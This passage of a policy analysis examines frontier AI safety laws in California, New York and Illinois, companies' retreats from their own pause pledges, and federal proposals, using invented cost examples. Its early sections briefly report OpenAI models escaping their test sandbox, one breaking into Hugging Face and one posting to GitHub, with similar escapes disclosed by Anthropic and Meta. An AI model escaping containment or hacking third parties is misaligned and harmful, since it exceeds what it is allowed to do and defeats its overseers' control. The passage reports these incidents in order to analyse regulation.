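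The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, is the only one that might have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is arguable, because OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, the state would still have needed to show both deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

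SB 1047 had defined incidents more broadly, and Wiener told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the July incident. That is plausible, though he was running for Congress and had an interest in defending his vetoed bill. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law.

Reporting the incident to the state would have added little burden for OpenAI, since it described the incident publicly anyway. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes. KQED points out that other developers' silence doesn't prove that their models stayed contained. Any company that kept quiet about an escape avoided the bad publicity that these three received. A broader reporting duty would shift some of the burden to the silent companies, which hardly seems a fault in the rule.

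The effect would be modest, because the public would see only anonymised summaries. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) says the first summary is due by 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported or whether those reports have revealed any problems. In September, state lawmakers told Mission Local it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following the law.

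### OpenAI's request to extend the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls this the first request by a major AI lab to change the law. OpenAI wanted three things:

- The law should cover frontier models that are still in training or under evaluation.
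- Developers should have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents.
- Developers should have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that it can't get around their internal controls.

Its definition of a serious incident covered only conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in closely fits that definition, but another escape that OpenAI disclosed the same week probably wouldn't. In that incident, an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub.

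OpenAI was not clearly asking for a law that it already followed. The July incident had shown that its controls on models under test were inadequate, and it was rewriting its safety rules. But a law's added cost depends on what a company would have spent without it. After such a public failure, OpenAI was likely to spend heavily on monitoring whatever California did, so the amendment might have added little to its costs. A competitor that had suffered no public failure, or had disclosed none, would have had less reason to spend the money voluntarily. After an accident, a company can therefore propose a law that its earlier practices fell short of and still face little added cost.

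OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models during training if the amendment failed, which weakened this inference. If it had promised to do so, its added cost would have been easier to judge and its request more credible.

Calvin welcomed the proposal because many policymakers still didn't realise that a model could be dangerous before its release, but he found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny". Pranav Dixit, a Business Insider reporter, suggested more cynically that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. An unnamed Google DeepMind employee told him that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off and asked whether xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. The chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim, had asked for action before OpenAI did, calling on 3 August for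 a law forcing AI companies to disclose such hacks.

Chen (2026) also reported the request in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It came in the last days of California's legislative session, and there is no sign that the legislature acted in time. Neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's responded when Politico asked about the request. In November, Ziosi still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California would need to add.

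### New York's amended law

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. According to the Reason Foundation, the earlier bill covered models based on their training cost, including some that cost as little as $5 million. The amended law uses California's computing and revenue thresholds and requires almost the same framework and transparency reports.

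The earlier bill also required outside audits. Negotiators removed that requirement after months of heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). As with the EU's code, lobbying seems to have eased the rules for every developer rather than tightened them for the laggards.

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists the differences that remained. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and the period starts once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. But Gluck finds that the two laws define incidents identically, so the shorter deadline would not have helped with the July break-in.

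Large developers must also register with New York's Department of Financial Services, name their major owners and share the cost of running the programme. These duties were new to every company, and a company's safety record doesn't change what it pays. The department can write detailed rules without new legislation, so it can tighten a standard after seeing what the best companies can do, as Puller's model assumes. This leaves a developer less freedom to relax its safety practices than it has under California's law.

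### Illinois and the yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The act follows the same template as the California and New York laws, with one major addition: large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

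| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |

The Illinois reporting deadline comes from da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties and says most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits.

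An auditor in Illinois checks whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. Suppose an audit costs $40,000 per promise. If Firm A's framework contains 50 promises and Firm B's contains five, the more careful Firm A pays $2 million a year and Firm B pays $200,000. But an audit would also burden a company that has promised a lot and done little of it, because the auditor would force it either to do the work or to lower its promises in public.

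TechNet, a trade group that had also objected to parts of SB 53, opposed the audits. According to the Springfield Business Journal, its representative told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute lends some support to that objection. An auditor would have had to decide what OpenAI's ambiguous sentence meant, and even California's attorney general had not publicly said how to read it.

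### Who backed the new laws, and what they already did

By 2026 Anthropic was no longer the only major developer backing such laws. OpenAI had supported New York's law, and both companies supported the Illinois bill while the legislature was considering it. They had the two highest grades for safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's index, so their support at first looks like leaders asking for a rule that would mostly burden others.

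The audit requirement went beyond what at least one of the companies was known to do. The institute credited Anthropic's framework with commitments to third-party audits, which doesn't show that any had taken place. It praised OpenAI for extensive outside testing of its models, but an audit would check whether the company did what it said it would. OpenAI therefore backed a requirement that it would probably have to spend money to meet. The institute recommended that Google DeepMind and Meta set up independent audits too, so they seem to have been no further ahead.

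OpenAI's change of position is easier to understand given its earlier preference for federal rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules until Congress turns them into a national standard. Once a company has written a framework for California, it can reuse most of it in New York and Illinois. The second and third laws therefore add little to the costs of a leading developer or of xAI, which limits how much either law could hurt a rival.

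Lawyers disagree about how uniform the state rules are. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Crowell & Moring see essentially a national framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, both in the three laws and in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

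The audit requirement in Illinois matters more than the differences in paperwork between the laws. A developer must let an outside auditor compare its framework with its records, so sending Illinois the framework it wrote for California isn't enough. If the auditors are strict, the Illinois law could become the first of these state laws to impose a substantial cost on a company whose practice falls short of its published policy. The first audits are not due until 2028, so nobody knows yet what they will cost or which companies will find them hardest.

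## Companies that weakened their own safety policies

A law that makes a company follow its own safety framework is only as strict as that framework, and companies often rewrite theirs. In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all changed what they had promised to do if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards.

These revisions are the best available evidence on the option to relax, which was worth $6 million a year to Firm A in the earlier example. That figure covered only the freedom to spend less on testing. The companies mostly kept a more valuable freedom, which was to continue building or releasing a model.

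### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), as a model's abilities became more dangerous. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outran its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

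After several revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But this version, from May 2025, also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect the same month. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by one of a few employees was unlikely to lead to this. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows that a company can ease a standard just as it takes effect.

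In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It separated what it planned to do itself from what it thought the entire industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress, in two situations:

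- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

This leaves out the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to.

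Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. This ambiguity made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had met ASL-3 at "reasonable costs", but one company might be unable to reach the higher levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls its own top standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

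Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and openly admitted that it was promising less. It also took on new duties, including a public risk report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, an outside review of that report.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Strictly speaking, Anthropic seems to have withdrawn a promise before having to keep it. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it said that the dilemma of pausing while others raced ahead "has not yet arisen". A binding law could have prevented Anthropic from withdrawing the promise.

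### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI made its main change earlier, in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

- confirm that the risks in the wider world had really changed;
- publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment;
- conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
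- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes in frontier AI. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it and a complaint that OpenAI had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's rewrite because it applies only after a competitor has released something dangerous, and OpenAI's own rules require it to disclose any use of the clause. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions.

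Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company still doesn't release a model with "high" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a "critical" model also needs safeguards during development. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this "isn't much of a commitment", because the text is vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. That vagueness may matter more than the clause about rivals, since a company that can decide what counts as "sufficiently" will rarely need an exception.

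### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind softened its commitment on what to do if a model reaches a warning threshold before its safeguards are ready. Its first framework said the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or else add protocols such as more precise tests (Google DeepMind, 2024). Nine months later, the company wrote that its response "may involve" a hold (Google DeepMind, 2025). The change is smaller than the two phrases suggest, because the first framework already allowed the company to add protocols instead of pausing.

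Google's framework also came to depend more on what other companies do. The 2025 version allowed Google DeepMind to adjust its recommended security levels if a model's abilities were no different from those of widely available models that had caused no severe harm. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Google makes this comparison part of its ordinary assessment, whereas OpenAI treats a rival's bad behaviour as a reason for a publicly announced exception.

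Google gives a reason similar to Anthropic's, arguing that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework the company's "most comprehensive approach yet". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, notes that the company has tightened some rules since April 2026, tracking some risks earlier and setting a higher security standard against misuse.

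Meta's revision is the hardest to judge. Meta (2025) had labelled its response to critical risk "Stop development" and its response to high risk "Do not release". In April 2026 Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* changed the labels to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". That looks like a clear retreat, but the rules under the labels are less clear:

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
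|---|---|---|
| When development is critically risky | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe scenario | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to one |
| When development may continue | Once Meta has identified adequate safeguards | Once safeguards are "defined, implemented and validated", or risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| What Meta compares the model with | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, leaving out general-purpose AI |
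| Loss of control over AI | Not covered | Covered |

The third row goes against the trend at the other companies. Under the old wording, a competitor's release of a dangerous model could have made the same abilities in Meta's model count for less, because the competitor's model would have been one of the existing tools. The new wording largely prevents this. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the revision as "more rigorous", which is partly fair. But the announcement doesn't mention the loss of "Stop development", and the phrase "acceptable levels" leaves Meta a great deal of discretion.

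### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute concluded in its July 2026 index that all four companies had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own as a model approached a danger line. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report to suggest that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

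The institute's staff gathered public documents and answers to a survey, which all four companies completed, and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators. Reviewers then graded the areas they knew best and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. None of the indicators is about pause pledges, so the finding is an overall judgement, not a score. The institute assumed that companies' official reports were truthful, though this finding depends more on the published wording than on what the companies reported about themselves.

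The companies don't appear to have answered the finding directly. The finding holds up best for Anthropic, which had made the firmest promise and explicitly withdrew it. It describes Google DeepMind's wording accurately, although "voided" would be too strong. OpenAI weakened its promise only under stated conditions. For Meta, the answer depends on whether the labels or the rules beneath them matter more. The institute's recommendations suggest a similar ranking, since the institute asks only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreats on pausing.

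None of this shows that any company cut its spending on safety. Anthropic, for example, promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

### If the earlier versions had been law

Suppose a legislature had copied each company's earlier wording into a law that the company couldn't change.

| Earlier wording | What the company could not have done | Cost up to the revision | Possible later cost |
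|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Little, since it had met ASL-3 at a reasonable cost | A halt of unknown length if it can't reach the higher levels |
| OpenAI, before April 2025 | Lower its requirements because a rival had released a risky model | Probably none | Sales lost to that rival |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Carry on without either a hold or extra protocols | Small, since it could add protocols | Small, for the same reason |
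| Meta, February 2025 | Keep developing a critical-risk model without adequate safeguards | Probably none | A halt while it looked for safeguards |

The rule probably cost Meta nothing before the revision, because Meta had apparently not built a model that would have triggered it. Meta released Muse Spark alongside the new framework, and its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model's remaining risks as acceptable.

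In 2026, OpenAI applied its existing rule on critical models when it judged that its unreleased model Astra posed critical cybersecurity risks, and it tightened its controls on training and testing. A legal version of that rule would have added little unless OpenAI had come under pressure to skip those controls.

Almost all of the cost therefore lies in the future and depends on how likely the firm is to have to stop. In the invented example, suppose Firm A's newest model brings in $2 billion a year and the next would bring in the same. A six-month delay to the next model would lose A $1 billion, so if the law had a 5 per cent chance each year of causing one, A's expected loss would be $50 million a year. That is more than the $40 million A spends on its whole safety programme and over eight times the $6 million that the option to relax was worth before. With $3 million for legal overhead,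 the law would add $53 million to A's costs.

Firm B, the laggard, would still have to pay 38 million to bring its programme up to standard. But if B's models were too weak to reach the danger line, B would face no risk of a halt and would gain some of A's customers if A had to halt. The law would then burden A, which proposed it, more than B. B would bear most of the burden only if its models were about as capable as A's, because it would then face the same 50 million as A on top of its own 38 million.

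The figure of 50 million also assumes that only A stops. If the same law stopped every developer at the same point, customers would have no better model to switch to, and A would lose fewer of them. Anthropic said it dropped its promise because others would race ahead. That reason is much weaker when the promise is a law that binds every developer, though a competitor in another country might be beyond the law's reach.

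### A fixed rule or a company's own text

Unlike the hypothetical laws in the table, SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a reason within 30 days. Anthropic holds itself to a slightly stricter rule, promising to publish a revised policy no later than the day it takes effect.

The timing of the revisions shows how little such a law restrains a company. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic rewrote its policy, and for more than three months when Google and Meta revised theirs. Such a law would have required the companies to post a new document and explain it, which is roughly what they did anyway.

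In its announcement, Meta gave general reasons for the revision but did not mention removing "Stop development." If California accepted such an explanation as meeting the duty to give reasons, a company could drop its most important promise while describing only its improvements.

SB 53 may never have covered some of these promises, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI uses its older Preparedness Framework partly for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

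In the invented example, a fixed rule added 53 million dollars to A's costs. A law that enforces A's own policy adds little more than the 3 million in overhead, because A can remove the promise to stop as soon as it looks likely to be expensive. The critics' claim that codification costs the proposer almost nothing is therefore about right for a law like SB 53, but could be badly wrong for a law with fixed content. However, a law like SB 53 also costs B very little, so there is hardly any burden to shift.

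Fixing a policy's content in law also has serious drawbacks. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026, and many of the changes had nothing to do with competition. The first version required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, didn't require those safeguards. It also found that testing every three months led its staff to run frequent tests instead of better ones. If the 2023 text had been law, every developer would have had to follow these mistaken requirements until the legislature corrected them.

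A court would also have had trouble applying the thresholds. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models helped people with dangerous biology, and the results were ambiguous. If the company that built a model can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold, a judge probably can't either. A fixed rule would have to cover cases of doubt. Anthropic's practice was to apply the stricter safeguards in such cases, which is sensible for a company but would be expensive if the law required it of every developer.

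The EU's code takes an intermediate approach by requiring tests that are at least state of the art, so the standard can rise without a new law. A legislature could also let companies write their own policies but require them to give notice well before a weaker version takes effect, or to get a regulator's approval for it. Companies could then still correct bad tests, but they couldn't drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

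### Two readings of the retreats

The retreats can be read as evidence against the critics of codification. If the leading developers had been certain to keep their promises, a law requiring them to do so would have added almost no burden. But they kept the right to proceed when a competitor behaves badly, and Anthropic explained at length why the old promise might become impossible to keep. A law that fixed the old wording would have bound the leaders, and in the example it could have burdened the proposer more than the laggard.

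The other reading is that leading companies endorse only laws that let them weaken their own safety policies. In July 2024, when Anthropic's policy still included a promise to pause, the company asked California to require safety plans but let each developer decide what went into them. It later endorsed SB 53, which does that, and 19 months after its request it was free to drop the promise. OpenAI supported the New York and Illinois laws, which also rely on frameworks that companies write themselves. The audits under the Illinois law check only whether a company follows its own framework.

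The laws that passed fit the second reading well, but Anthropic's record doesn't fit it completely. The company told Governor Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, although the bill would have let the state sue a developer whose plan fell short of reasonable care. It had also asked for liability that depended partly on the quality of a company's plan. Its 2026 policy recommends that third parties decide whether each frontier developer's safety arguments are good enough, which would prevent Anthropic, as well as its competitors, from weakening its safety standards on its own.

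Google and Meta pose a different problem for the second reading. Both lobbied against SB 53 even though it would have let them revise their frameworks almost at will.

By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support slowing or pausing development under certain conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such offer depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under verifiable terms. None offered to go first, and the proposals didn't define what would trigger or end a pause. A company might set such conditions because it sincerely feared being overtaken, or because it expected never to have to honour the offer.

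The two readings are compatible, because one is about what a fixed law would do and the other is about which laws companies support. The retreats are good evidence that a fixed law could be expensive for the leaders. They are weaker evidence about motive, since a company that fears careless competitors and a company that cares only about sales have the same reason to drop a promise that no other company has to keep. The two companies would differ over a law that imposed the dropped promise on every developer and didn't let them rewrite it. The first should want that law, even though it might one day have to stop, while the second would want it only if it expected its competitors to have to stop more often.

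## The federal proposals of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. In June it asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. OpenAI had published a plan for federal testing eight days earlier, and Google and Meta have also set out how they want the government to treat them. Much of what the four companies ask for is already their practice or close to it. But a few requests would heavily burden the company making them, and those are hard to explain with the codification argument.

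### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the Advanced AI Framework, the company's plan for a federal law. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would catch a rich developer with no sales, which has only light duties under SB 53. Covered companies would have to:

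- publish a safety framework and system cards, as California and New York already require;
- publish regular reports on their overall risk;
- have an independent evaluator publish a review of their tests and risk reports;
- secure their whole development environment against insiders as well as outsiders.

Anthropic already published frameworks, system cards and risk reports. Requiring protection against insiders may go beyond its own standard, which it narrowed in 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders. Its policy promised outside review only in some circumstances, so a general duty to get such review was new in June. But by October Anthropic had agreed to let the non-profit METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A company can therefore propose a rule it doesn't yet meet and start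 meeting it long before Congress votes.

Two parts of the framework go beyond anything a company can do voluntarily. The government could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's summary leaves out the liability rule it proposed to California in 2024, which could have cost the company a great deal.

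Anthropic narrowed the government's power to block when it turned the framework into a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could use the power only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals and called them "sensible policies".

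The wording of that test largely determines what the request would cost. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent annual chance of a six-month halt cost Firm A an expected $50 million a year. A narrow test that cut the chance to 1 per cent would reduce the expected loss to $10 million a year.

Even that may overstate the added cost, because the government can already stop a model. Two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the department cited undefined national security concerns. A law with narrow, written conditions could be better for Anthropic than such orders, provided it also stopped officials from using other powers to do the same thing. The order may help explain why Anthropic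 wanted tight conditions in October, though it can't explain the framework, which came first.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next

Amodei goes further in his two essays on "pacing". In September, he proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. Under his proposals, developers in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

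Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics could quote that against him, since Anthropic was among the leaders and would keep its position. But any rule that slows every competitor equally preserves the leaders' positions, whether or not it is a good rule.

The November essay turned these ideas into five principles for a law. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would require:

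- a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- tests by the government or licensed third parties, with power to block internal training as well as releases;
- evaluators embedded in the companies, much as supervisors work inside banks;
- a wait before a significantly more capable model can help improve the next one;
- limits on capability that a company could pass only with matching gains in safety and security.

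The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. A law that followed his advice would add 46 to 76 days to Anthropic's wait. The Straits Times linked the gap to pressure from investors in Anthropic, which had gone public earlier that month.

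A 60-day wait sets research back by less than 60 days, because researchers can go on using the previous model. The company loses about five and a half days if the new model would make research 10 per cent faster, and 30 days if it would double the speed. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a published forecasting model to calculate the combined effect over successive generations of AI models. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37.

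The limit would most burden companies whose new models speed up their research most, probably including Anthropic. METR found that AI help had made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times. Google had just credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, so the limit would affect it too (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). A laggard whose models help little with research would lose almost nothing, and it might not have to wait at all if its new model only matched what the leaders already had. This is the reverse of the pattern the codification argument predicts.

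The wait could also help competitors abroad. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China imposed no similar wait, each American wait would use up part of that lead.

A company risks little by asking for an expensive law that is unlikely to pass, so Anthropic's actions are better evidence than its requests. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and it is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. If Firm A delayed a model worth $2 billion a year by six weeks, it could lose up to $230 million in sales. The logic of Denicolò's signalling model implies that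 accepting such a loss is much stronger evidence than endorsing a law.

Parekh reports, however, that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic can end them if a rival gets too far ahead, and a law would take that option away.

Other critics think Anthropic is offering too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the inadequacy of 14 days "very nearly makes me speechless". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay but wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, and 126 days is about a third of one year. If these critics are right, the danger is that the rule would be too weak for everyone, rather than that it would shift costs.

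### What OpenAI, Google and Meta want

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares the policy statements of the largest developers. OpenAI wants every state law to require a public safety framework, incident reporting and independent audits. At the federal level, it wants to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing government body, and make it the main tester of models. OpenAI's agenda doesn't address whether the centre could stop a release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says the proposed evaluator can't block deployment. In that case, OpenAI would pay for tests and audits without facing the much larger risk of a halted release.

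Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. A developer would self-certify any "significantly more capable" model to FARO before releasing it. Established audit firms would check companies every year, at first only on whether they had followed their own stated process. Google already tests its models and publishes a framework, so this plan fits the critics' argument better than Anthropic's does. The audits would probably be new for Google, since the Future of Life Institute was still recommending in July that it set them up. An equal fee for every developer would favour Google, while a fee based on revenue would make Google pay a larger share.

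Meta rejects review before release, saying that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". It proposes instead that companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. This would burden Meta somewhat, but it would protect the company's release dates, which are worth far more. In the earlier example, a 30-day delay cost up to $164 million.

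| | Already does | New for the company | Leaves out or rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework, system cards, risk reports; outside assessment since October | Government power to block; a 60- to 90-day wait; fines tied to revenue | A general pause |
| OpenAI | Framework; outside testing | Yearly or other regular audits of its compliance | Any clear power to stop a release |
| Google | Framework; its own tests before release | Annual audits; certification to FARO | A discretionary government power to block |
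| Meta | Framework; its own tests before release | Regular government access to partly trained models | Review before release; outside audits |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since gone further than the company's policy agenda. In November he proposed that developers agree not to pass common limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means a more capable model. Such a limit would stop the leader first and let others catch up, so it could easily hurt OpenAI more than a developer that is behind.

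Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures, which developers rarely share, and said he was eager to work on common measures. But he warned that loss doesn't capture the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company that was strong in that stage could keep improving under a limit based on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure, though they think such a limit would still do some good. Pachocki proposed a commitment among developers, not a law, so any company could withdraw.

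### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan that covers:

- internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
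- oversight staff with enough authority to keep models from hacking other systems;
- assessment by outside parties;
- an independent committee of the board to review reports on the company's progress.

The White House announced no penalty for breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Like the 2023 commitments, it depends on companies keeping their word.

Making the accord compulsory would change the least for Anthropic, which already has METR assessing its practices. OpenAI and Google had both proposed audits, so they would mainly lose the freedom to stop them. Meta signed an accord that calls for outside audits, but its policy statement doesn't mention them. The largest change would probably be at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had seen no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

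The accord reduces the cost a later law would add. Suppose it leads Firm B to raise its safety spending from $5 million a year to $15 million. If B would keep spending that much without a law, a law requiring the same spending adds only the $3 million of legal overhead. If there is an even chance that B would return to $5 million, B's expected spending without the law is $10 million, and the law adds $8 million. This is still far less than the $38 million in the original example, because B made most of the change before the law.

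A law would also reach developers that didn't sign the accord. Amazon and Microsoft build AI models but weren't among its six signatories, so they could face new audit costs if they met the law's thresholds. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. But Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that advances in AI had helped make an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

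### Gomez, Teachout and Sacks

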